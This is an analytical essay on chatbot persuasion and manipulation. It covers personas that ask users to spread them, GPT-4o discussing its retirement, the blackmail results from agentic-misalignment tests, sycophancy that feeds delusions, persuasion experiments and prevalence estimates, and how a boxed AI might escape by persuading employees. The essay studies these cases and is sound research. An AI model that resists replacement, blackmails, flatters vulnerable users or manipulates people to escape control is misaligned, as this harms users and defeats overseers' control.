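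### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some mourning a companion, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was perhaps 800,000 people, since ChatGPT had around 800 million users.

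This is the only episode in which people's efforts kept a model in service, for about six months. A simpler explanation than recruitment by the model is that users had lost something they liked, and fans campaign to save television programmes for the same reason. In its announcement of GPT-5, quoted in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI said that it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in targeted tests, and that such cuts can make users less satisfied.

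Unlike a television programme facing cancellation, though, GPT-4o could discuss its own retirement. Some users asked it how it felt about being retired and posted its replies. It would have learned of the plan from users or from a web search, because OpenAI made the decision long after training the model. Showing that GPT-4o was recruiting defenders would require logs in which it raised its own survival with people who had not mentioned the subject, and did so more often with those who could help.

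### Personas that users copied and spread

Adele Lopez, writing on LessWrong in September 2025, described something that looks more like reproduction. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez traced a family of chatbot personas that began to appear in large numbers that spring, mostly in conversations with GPT-4o. They claimed to have awakened, talked a great deal about spirals and recursion, and treated the user as a partner in a mission. Many of these users then did things that helped the persona to last or spread:

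- They posted short texts, which they called seeds, for other people to paste into their own chatbots in order to call up a similar persona.
- They saved descriptions of the persona so that they could restore it in a new conversation or a different company's model.
- They published manifestos and argued for AI rights, often in text that the chatbot had written.

Here, chatbots did make the same requests to people who didn't know each other, and carrying out those requests could have had the intended effect. A seed can produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and text posted on a public forum may end up in a later model's training data.

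However, if a user pastes GPT-4o's text into a competitor's chatbot, GPT-4o gains nothing. A character, or just a style of writing, survives because different models can adopt it. Yudkowsky's prediction was about a machine that wants to escape, and a model that helped a character move to a rival system would be a strange example of that.

"Parasitic" is a reasonable description if it means only that the persona does the user some harm as it spreads, since biological parasites don't need intentions either. How often users were harmed is less clear, because Lopez worked from what people chose to post, and someone who tried a seed once and found the result boring had little reason to write about it.

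### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model was continuing a story. Its training text includes a lot of science fiction about captive machines and many romances about two people alone against the world. A user who asks whether the chatbot is conscious, or seems to hope so, gives the model the opening of such a story. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests more generally that a chatbot which talks about its own survival may be playing a character who would say such things. The paper also warns that this is little comfort if the character's actions have real effects.

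That warning applies to Google's description of the Gavalas conversations as fantasy role-play. The description could be accurate about the model and still be a poor defence, because a person who asks whether he is in a game and is told he isn't hasn't agreed to play one.

The second explanation is selection by users. Chatbots produce many different personas, and people save and share some far more often than others. Suppose that one persona in 1,000 asks its user to preserve and spread it, and that users do so for 30% of these personas but only 1% of the rest. If every shared persona leads to the same number of new ones like itself, the ratio of personas that ask to those that don't grows 30-fold with each round of sharing. Personas that ask rise from 0.1% of the total to about 3% after one round, 47% after two and 96% after three. This growth doesn't depend on any persona being able to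 predict that asking works. Real copying is far less faithful, but even weak selection could make the personas that spread look as if they were trying to survive.

Selection explains Lopez's personas well but not the Gavalas case, because nobody reported that Gavalas had pasted in someone else's text. The story explanation fits Gavalas and Lemoine better. Both explanations can also be true at once, with the characters coming from fiction and users choosing which of them last.

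The third explanation is that the model has a goal, such as staying in operation, and uses people to achieve it. This is plausible. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gavalas used, blackmailed him in 95% of the runs.

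Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The scenario reads like a thriller, so the models may have been playing a part there too, but one would expect the opposite result if Claude had been acting out a story for fun. The blackmail was also well chosen, because the executive could stop the replacement and had a secret to protect, whereas it was useless to send a man with no access to Google's computers to look for a robot in a storage centre.

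### How to tell the explanations apart

To test the three explanations against each other, an experimenter would need situations in which they predict different behaviour, such as the four suggested in the table. More transcripts of chatbots claiming to be prisoners wouldn't help much, because all three explanations predict them.

| Test | If it is a story | If users selected it | If the model has a goal |
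|---|---|---|---|
| Start new conversations with no memory or pasted text | Requests appear when the user raises the theme | Requests are rare until someone pastes in a seed | Requests appear on unrelated topics too, when they might work |
| Offer a dull method that would work and an exciting one that wouldn't | The chatbot prefers the exciting one | It prefers whichever resembles the copied text | It prefers the dull one |
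| Compare users who have useful access with users who have none | Both hear similar requests | Both hear similar requests | Those with access hear more, and more persistent, requests |
| Retrain a model without fiction about captive AI | Requests become much rarer | Any persona that users like to copy still spreads | Requests continue in other words |

The second test could be quite easy to run. A researcher playing Gavalas's part could tell the chatbot that a friend at a data centre was ready to copy its files that afternoon, so there was no need to go to Doral. If the chatbot's messages were aimed at escape, it should drop the robot plan at once and ask about the friend. If it was telling a story, it would be more likely to treat the friend as a trap or insist on the mission.

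The third test needs records that only the companies have. Google could search its logs for other users who received missions and check whether the requests became more practical when the user was an engineer. A negative result would be informative about today's chatbots but less informative about a much stronger machine in Bostrom's covert phase, which would avoid leaving such a pattern. Gemini was far less discreet if, as alleged, it told a man who could do nothing about it that it was a captive superintelligence, in a conversation Google could read.

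### Yudkowsky and Soares on AI psychosis

Yudkowsky, who made the box prediction, has not said that these episodes fulfil it. He and Soares published their account of AI psychosis in August 2025, before Gavalas died. They say the models don't seem strategic. For example, when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. This example is close to the third test in the table. They see local behaviour that pushes towards psychosis, but no consistent plan to produce as much of it as possible.

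Yudkowsky and Soares think the cases also matter because the models steer towards results that nobody intended, even though they seem to know better. ChatGPT can describe how to treat a vulnerable person and then fail to do it. They compare this to an imaginary man called John, who agrees that it's wrong to flatter someone on the edge of psychosis, can explain why, and then does it to his friends. They argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, whether or not his friends were already fragile.

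The comparison assumes that the model recognises its situation, as John does, but there is some reason to doubt this. Gemini saw through Allan Brooks's supposed discovery when he described it in a fresh conversation, but it too slipped into such a spiral when journalists from The New York Times tested whether it could. A model that judges worse from inside a conversation than from outside may be continuing the text in front of it rather than disregarding what it knows. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that this is their point, since what a model knows doesn't reliably govern what it does. But that reply makes the failure sound less like John's character and more like a loss of perspective.

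Critics also dispute how alien the behaviour is. Barnett and colleagues think it looks human, and flattery, romantic promises and conspiracy theories are all familiar human behaviour. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that a chatbot is "not an entity with a self purpose or agenda". Lior's description fits the useless missions but is harder to reconcile with the blackmail results.

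The claim that nobody intended this behaviour also needs qualifying. OpenAI didn't want deluded customers, but it reportedly chose the April 2025 update partly because users came back more often. If rewarding the model for things like return visits produced the behaviour, the model behaved roughly as its training encouraged, and the company failed to foresee the result. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this a version of their claim that developers don't get what they train for. One could equally say that the developers got what they rewarded, in which case better rewards might fix much of the problem.

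The two men expected companies to reduce AI psychosis with patches, so it doesn't count against them that newer models produce much less delusional content in tests. They also predicted that other strange behaviour would keep appearing as developers suppressed each visible symptom. That prediction could turn out to be false, but it would be hard to tell when it had failed because they gave no date or rate.

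Their most relevant evidence for the box prediction is that many of those affected had no history of mental illness, which they call a "small amount of evidence" about manipulating healthy people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people having a first psychotic episode have, by definition, never had one before. They put ChatGPT's daily users at nearly 200 million and the lifetime chance of a psychotic episode at about 3%. If first episodes were spread evenly over 60 years of life, about 100,000 of those users would have one each year even without chatbots.

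Brooks is a better example for their purpose. He gave up his belief once Gemini contradicted it, which would be surprising if he had been about to fall ill anyway. ChatGPT probably did mislead a fairly healthy man, but he responded by warning the authorities, which did not benefit ChatGPT.

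## How persuasive are chatbots when told to persuade?

Nobody had asked ChatGPT to convince Allan Brooks of anything. To measure how persuasive chatbots can be, researchers have to give them a position to argue for and compare them with skilled human persuaders given the same task. Sceptics had reasons to expect the chatbots to do poorly.

### The case for doubt

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast about global problems, the economist Bryan Caplan said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". He said words don't work that way, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed.

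Caplan's claim is mainly about the listener. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word messages, and a superintelligence could presumably search through them better than anyone else, but that wouldn't help if none of them worked. Caplan therefore rejects Yudkowsky's premise that for any listener, some series of messages would succeed, at least when the series is very short and the act is one the listener desperately wants to avoid. The suicides described earlier don't refute him, because they followed weeks or months of conversation. His example doesn't refute Yudkowsky either, because a gatekeeper talks for hours and the AI asks him for something much less drastic than his own death.

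Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, makes a more systematic case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if our ancestors had usually been worse off for believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening. Since we do listen, we must be fairly good at telling useful messages from harmful ones. We check whether a claim is plausible, whether the arguments for it are good and whether we trust the source. Mercier thinks people today more often reject true claims than accept false ones. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have all heard the correct account.

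Mercier applied this to AI in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that fake news makes up at most 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that most of its readers are political extremists who already agree with it. A propagandist can hire someone to write an article for a few thousand dollars, but getting people to read it costs far more. A machine that writes a thousand more articles, or one brilliant book, would do little to get them read. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people tend to resist new ideas, but argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested deception can work.

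Mercier made an exception for conversation. He supposed that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. But he couldn't see how anyone would do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. This was the weakest part of his case even then, since millions of people were already choosing to spend time talking to chatbots.

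### Altman's forecast

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, adds that this may lead to "some very strange outcomes". Yudkowsky had argued that a machine with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhumanly persuasive. Altman's forecast is bolder about timing because it puts persuasion first. He gave no date and didn't say how to measure superhuman persuasion.

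The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) concludes that events in 2025 proved him right. Its main evidence is the crisis cases, including those of Sewell Setzer and Thongbue Wongbandue, and it counts constant availability and validation as persuasion. This is too broad, because superhuman persuasion means changing minds more than the best human persuaders can. We don't know how a flattering human friend, available at all hours, would have affected the same people.

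### Four experiments against skilled humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made the comparison that Altman's forecast needs. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people on the receiving end. The first three were about opinions, and each conversation went as follows:

1. A participant in an online survey rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100.
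2. Software randomly matched the participant with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral instead.
3. The two exchanged typed messages. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the position again.

A persuader's effect is the difference between its participants' final ratings and the control group's, adjusted for people's starting ratings. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

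To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers held a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 ordinary people. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best performers in each skilled group won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
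|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

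After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, the most persuasive person, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four points below the AI.

### What a shift of 13 points means

The AI's average effect in these experiments was about 13 points. Someone who would otherwise have ended up at 40, mildly against a policy, would on average end up at 53, barely in favour. The average would be the same if everybody moved by 13 points or if one person in five moved by 65 and nobody else moved.

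Of the people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. The difference is large, but the percentages don't show how many firm opponents changed their minds, because a person who goes from 45 to 55 counts as a convert while one who goes from 5 to 40 doesn't. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to the position and 3.7 points among those who started out more favourable. Part of that gap may be because people who already agree have less room to move.

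Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is perhaps surprising, since these people had talked about the issue for only a quarter of an hour.

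### Getting people to part with money

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked either to the AI (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in this experiment) or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

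The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. In *Import AI 462*, Clark gives the AI's lead over the canvassers as 10.8 pence, a figure from an earlier version of the paper. In the later version, the lead is 14.7 pence.

The AI did better than the canvassers mainly by getting donors to give more. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. That difference is the more relevant measure of whether AI can turn a refusal into consent. Participants were also giving away money they had just received from the researchers. When the researchers offered them a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

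### Where the advantage came from

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write at the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

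The slowed AI may even have been slightly less efficient than the debaters. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation to achieve the same result they achieved with 280. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, nearly seven times as many as the coached debaters, and its effect was about 1.4 times as large.

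Persuasiveness seems to depend on how many factual claims fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, covering both human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims, but both results suggest that more claims make a conversation more persuasive.

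Flattery doesn't explain the AI's lead well, because the AI often had to argue against what participants believed rather than agree with them. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much, so warmth may have played some part.

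The AI won by making more claims than the debaters, not by finding an argument that nobody could resist. Such an argument would presumably have worked at human speed too, unless it needed more than 350 words. Adding claims had diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If every further tripling added another four, the AI would need more than half a million claims to move people by 50 points on average, which is more than anyone would read. A more capable AI might find a better method.

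The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the number of all claims, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of it was wrong. This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people have good defences against falsehood. In his favour, the participants had a few minutes, little at stake and no particular reason to be suspicious.

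### Out-persuading experts and controlling a mind

An AI could be superhuman at persuasion, meaning more persuasive than any human, and still fail to persuade a particular listener. Yudkowsky's strong box claim, that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through text, therefore requires more than outperforming human persuaders, because the AI must also overcome the listener's power to refuse.

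Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to open the box starts at 5 out of 100, and he will open it only if it passes 90. A debater who moves him by 8 points gets him to 13, and an AI that moves him by 13 gets him to 18. The AI is the better persuader, but neither persuades him to open the box. The participants in the experiments were also much easier to move than he would be, because they hadn't resolved to refuse and nobody would blame them for changing a survey answer.

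These results aren't evidence that a determined gatekeeper would hold out, either. The people playing the AI in the box games had hours and could use whatever might work on the gatekeeper, while the models in the experiments typically had 14 minutes and mostly used facts about public policy. The results do answer one doubt about the games, whether machines would ever match the human players' skill. AI now persuades strangers in text better than world-class debaters do, although debating isn't quite the skill that won those games.

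Altman's forecast has held up well. The models that beat the experts between October 2025 and May 2026 were not better than people at everything, so superhuman persuasion arrived before superhuman general intelligence, at least in typed conversations between strangers. Whether it arrived "well before" depends on when superhuman general intelligence arrives. His remark about strange outcomes is too vague for the experiments to test.

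Mercier was partly right too. He agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that persuasive ability might level off not far above the most persuasive humans, and a four-point lead over coached champions is consistent with that. He had also said that good arguments change minds most. His point about attention still applies to anyone with a message to spread, because the researchers had to pay participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical conversation. People talk to chatbots without being paid, but they usually choose the subject.

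In 2021, Beth Barnes doubted that short conversations could change people much. She was wrong about the immediate effect but nearly right about the lasting one. Caplan's claim stands, since nobody has shown that words, however many, can make a person do whatever the speaker wants.

### Were these skills at work in the crisis cases?

In the experiments, researchers told the AI which position to argue for. In most of the crisis cases, the chatbot built on an idea the user already had, which doesn't require skill at changing minds.

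Giving people a lot of information, which persuades them about policy, may also help to sustain delusions. ChatGPT gave Brooks many specific, false claims about his theory, and participants in the experiments felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Someone alone with a chatbot could likewise mistake a large amount of invented detail for evidence. Researchers could test this by counting the factual claims in the logs of delusional spirals and seeing whether users became more convinced after the passages with the most claims.

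Even so, a model's persuasiveness in experiments is a poor guide to how it will behave in delusional spirals. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best persuader in the experiments, but most of the messages in the logs of delusional spirals came from GPT-4o. That may only reflect how many people used GPT-4o, but there is no reason to expect the rankings to match. A persuasive model can also protect people by arguing against false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, as well as others in which they talked people into them.

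A chatbot that argues poorly can still do harm by agreeing with a user in crisis who believes something false. A company that tests only how well its model argues for an assigned position could therefore miss the behaviour seen in the crisis cases. To detect it, the company would have to test the model in long conversations with users who already hold a false belief, and check whether it ever disagrees.

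## Who was moved: resolved gatekeepers and ordinary users

How persuasive a machine has to be depends on who is listening. The AI player in Yudkowsky's games had to persuade someone who had resolved to refuse, while the chatbots in the crisis cases were usually talking to someone who enjoyed the conversation and had brought up the initial idea.

### Two kinds of listener

| | Gatekeeper in the box games | User in the crisis cases |
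|---|---|---|
| Warning | Knows that the AI player will try to get out | Expects help or company |
| Attitude to the act | Has resolved to refuse | Often drawn to it, or to the belief behind it |
| Contact | Usually a few hours | From about 1,000 words to more than 300 hours |
| Freedom to leave | Must stay for the agreed time | Can stop at any moment |
| Other people | Nobody to consult | Free to ask anyone |

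The warning and the resolution make the gatekeeper harder to move, and most users had neither. Some users even defer to the chatbot's judgement from the start. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one recurring pattern, people called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did.

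The conditions in the last two rows should protect the user, since most people who find a chatbot tedious or strange presumably close it. But the people who stay for hundreds of hours are then the ones who find the conversation rewarding. No rule required Allan Brooks to stay, yet he spent 300 hours talking to a chatbot, as long as 150 box games of the minimum length.

Users could also ask other people, but some stopped asking or stopped believing the answers. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, compares their situation to folie à deux, a rare condition in which a recluse adopts the delusions of a psychotic person they live with. Separating the two usually cures the recluse. Alexander suspects that most people stay sane partly because they sense which ideas their friends would find absurd. Someone who talks mainly to a chatbot loses that check,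 and the chatbot returns each odd idea in a slightly stronger form.

Another difference is that the gatekeeper wins by saying no, while a user who rejects what the chatbot tells them may have to give up a great discovery or their only companion.

### Alexander's survey

The crisis cases can't show how easily chatbots move people, because they leave out everyone who was unaffected. Alexander tried to estimate the missing number by surveying his readers, and got 4,156 responses. He didn't tell them the subject beforehand, so people with a story about AI psychosis had no special reason to take part.

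The main question was whether respondents, their families, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, reporting 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers. Adding the 100 friends made 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 across the survey, which gives about one case per 8,000 people. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

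Hardly anyone could list their 100 closest friends, so the figure of 150 looks like the weak point. Alexander checked it by also asking how many of these people had an identical twin and how many were called Michael. The method came within 0.1 percentage points of the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels).

This is good evidence that Alexander had the number of contacts about right, but weaker evidence that he had the number of cases right. People who know that a friend is called Michael may not know that he has a delusion, and a respondent who has read about AI psychosis may see it in a friend who is just excited about a new idea. Alexander accepts that he could count only cases that friends noticed. His readers are also richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people, and he isn't sure which way that biases the result. He offers the rate only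 as an order of magnitude.

Respondents described 66 cases clearly enough for him to classify. He excluded six that didn't sound psychotic, such as people treating a chatbot as a romantic partner, and classified the other 60.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness that predated the chatbot | 19 |
| Other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
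| No known risk factors, and the person became merely eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and the person became psychotic | 6 |

The last row is a tenth of the total, so Alexander puts the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 people a year.

Even those six cases could be coincidence. The 3% lifetime risk of psychosis that Yudkowsky and Soares use works out at about 50 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, so roughly 310 of 623,400 people would have a first episode within a year even without chatbots. Coincidence would account for all six cases if just 2% of those 310 people happened to be using a chatbot heavily when they fell ill and a friend blamed the chatbot. If chatbots did cause all six, they raised the number of first episodes by about 2%, which would be far too small an increase for Torous or any other psychiatrist to notice in a clinic.

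### From a small percentage to a large number

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates from users' conversations that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimates that 0.15% have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

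ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% of that is 560,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives this figure, along with 1.2 million for suicidal users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new percentages. If the rates hadn't changed, the totals would have been about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

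These figures count users who showed signs of being psychotic or suicidal, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Any group of 800 million people includes many such people. Suppose 0.5% of users, or 4 million people, had a psychotic illness, and one in seven of them wrote something in a given week that revealed it. About 570,000 users would then show signs of psychosis, even if ChatGPT had made none of them worse or had helped half of them. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would have to find people who showed no signs at first, see how many developed them, and compare that rate with the rate among similar people who rarely or never used a chatbot.

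It is also uncertain how many of the signs are real. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to catch most of these rare conversations will also raise false alarms. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, where they used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The share that counted as mental health conversations was 0.21% if a real person had to be asking for help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% if any mention of mental health was enough. In a test against human reviewers, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations, so false alarms alone could account for the entire 4.90%.

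Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring influence, because they rated whether a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for this, although about 1 in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. They rated potential because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. In the transcripts that did show it, a few users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harms got more approval than average.

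### What clinicians wrote down

Medical records add a clinician's judgement that the person was ill. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. The researchers sorted the cases by Torous's four roles. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six, and was the catalyst in only three.

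Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots for things like recipes. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so these first episodes don't necessarily mean that chatbots are making healthy people ill. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, though many people would get worse at that stage anyway.

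UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who developed it after using a chatbot. Her doctors published what is probably the first clinical case report of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal. They use the term "AI-associated", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the illness.

The Danish review mentioned earlier found apparent harm in 38 of nearly 54,000 patients, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, calls this "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, because the search could find only what staff had written down. He adds that the rise in such notes is probably due in part to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. Some patients had used chatbots in ways that may have helped them.

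| Source | Cases counted | Among whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | AI psychosis that friends noticed, in about a year | Respondents' contacts | 1 in 8,000 |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users in one week | 1 in 1,400 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened | Mental health patients at one US centre | 1 in 7,700 |
| Aarhus University | Apparent harm of any kind | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | 1 in 1,400 |

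The agreement between some of these rates is no reason to trust them more. Bergson and colleagues write that their result converges with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients in care over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in one week. The Bergson rate is also nearly the same as Alexander's, which is odd, because psychiatric patients should be at much greater risk than blog readers' friends. The medical notes probably miss most cases, and Alexander's respondents probably reported too many.

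### A user who knew the warnings

Few of these people would have thought of themselves as gatekeepers. The real user closest to a forewarned gatekeeper may be blaked, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years, knew how language models work and had thought Blake Lemoine had lost his mind. In the LessWrong post *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, blaked (2023) described falling in love with a chatbot character over several days.

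He had used Character.AI to create "Charlotte", which he described in one line as an artificial general intelligence designed to be the ultimate girlfriend. He expected crude flattery but got long philosophical conversations and sarcasm as sharp as his own. Eventually the character asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and it kept returning to the question. He replied that he had no access to the model's files, but then began to plan how he could train another model on their conversations so that Charlotte would survive with a better memory. He even imagined putting the character in charge of a future superhuman AI. The character lost its hold on him when he restarted the chat with the same description and Charlotte talked cheerfully about manipulating people's emotions.

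Although blaked had the gatekeeper's knowledge, he had not resolved to resist. He had designed the character himself and gone looking for a romance. He was also depressed after a bad year and had just come out of a relationship. When a reader described what happened as willful self-deception for the sake of a certain kind of experience, blaked said this was exactly what he had struggled to put into words. He never released anything, and he was guessing, soon after a fright, when he said he might have been "helpless to resist" a real superhuman AI.

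Understanding how a language model works doesn't protect everyone from becoming attached to it. When blaked became attached to one, he writes, understanding the mechanics "didn't matter one bit". He is a better counterexample than Weizenbaum's secretary, who may never have learned how ELIZA worked. We can't judge from his account how often this happens, because it is one of the stories that people chose to post. We also can't judge whether the warnings were useless, since he might have taken months to stop without them, instead of days.

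Readers who replied described different experiences. One had made GPT-3, an earlier model, play an interviewee and asked it ever more ridiculous questions until the character broke down screaming. He felt the start of an anxiety attack at the thought that he might have tortured a sentient being. Another, who had spent hundreds of hours with language models, said the illusion collapsed when he compared several possible continuations, because the same character might be a man in one and a woman in another. But blaked had also seen alternative replies and had explained them away, so this simple check may not protect every gatekeeper.

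### One guard or hundreds of millions of users

A chatbot needs far less power over each person to move a few among hundreds of millions than to move one chosen guard. If, in the worst case, chatbots caused every psychosis case in Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 people a year, they would make 8,000 of 800 million users psychotic each year. The same chatbot would fail against a single guard picked at random 99,999 times out of 100,000. It would have to be 50,000 times as effective to have an even chance with that guard.

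A laboratory wouldn't pick its guard at random, either. An average of 1 in 100,000 could mean that everyone runs the same tiny risk, or that one person in 10,000 runs a 10% risk and the rest run none. The second is probably closer to the truth, because many of the people in Alexander's survey and the Vanderbilt records were already ill or at risk. A laboratory that could recognise vulnerable people could therefore avoid nearly all of the risk by not choosing them as guards. But it might not recognise them. For example, blaked would have seemed an excellent candidate because he had studied AI safety for years.

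A boxed AI regains the advantage of numbers if many people can open the box. If 1,000 employees could each do so, and Alexander's looser rate of 1 in 8,000 applied to them, the chance that at least one would have an episode within a year is 1 − (7,999/8,000)^1,000, or about 12%. Most such episodes wouldn't end in a release, but the machine would only have to persuade whichever employee was easiest to move.
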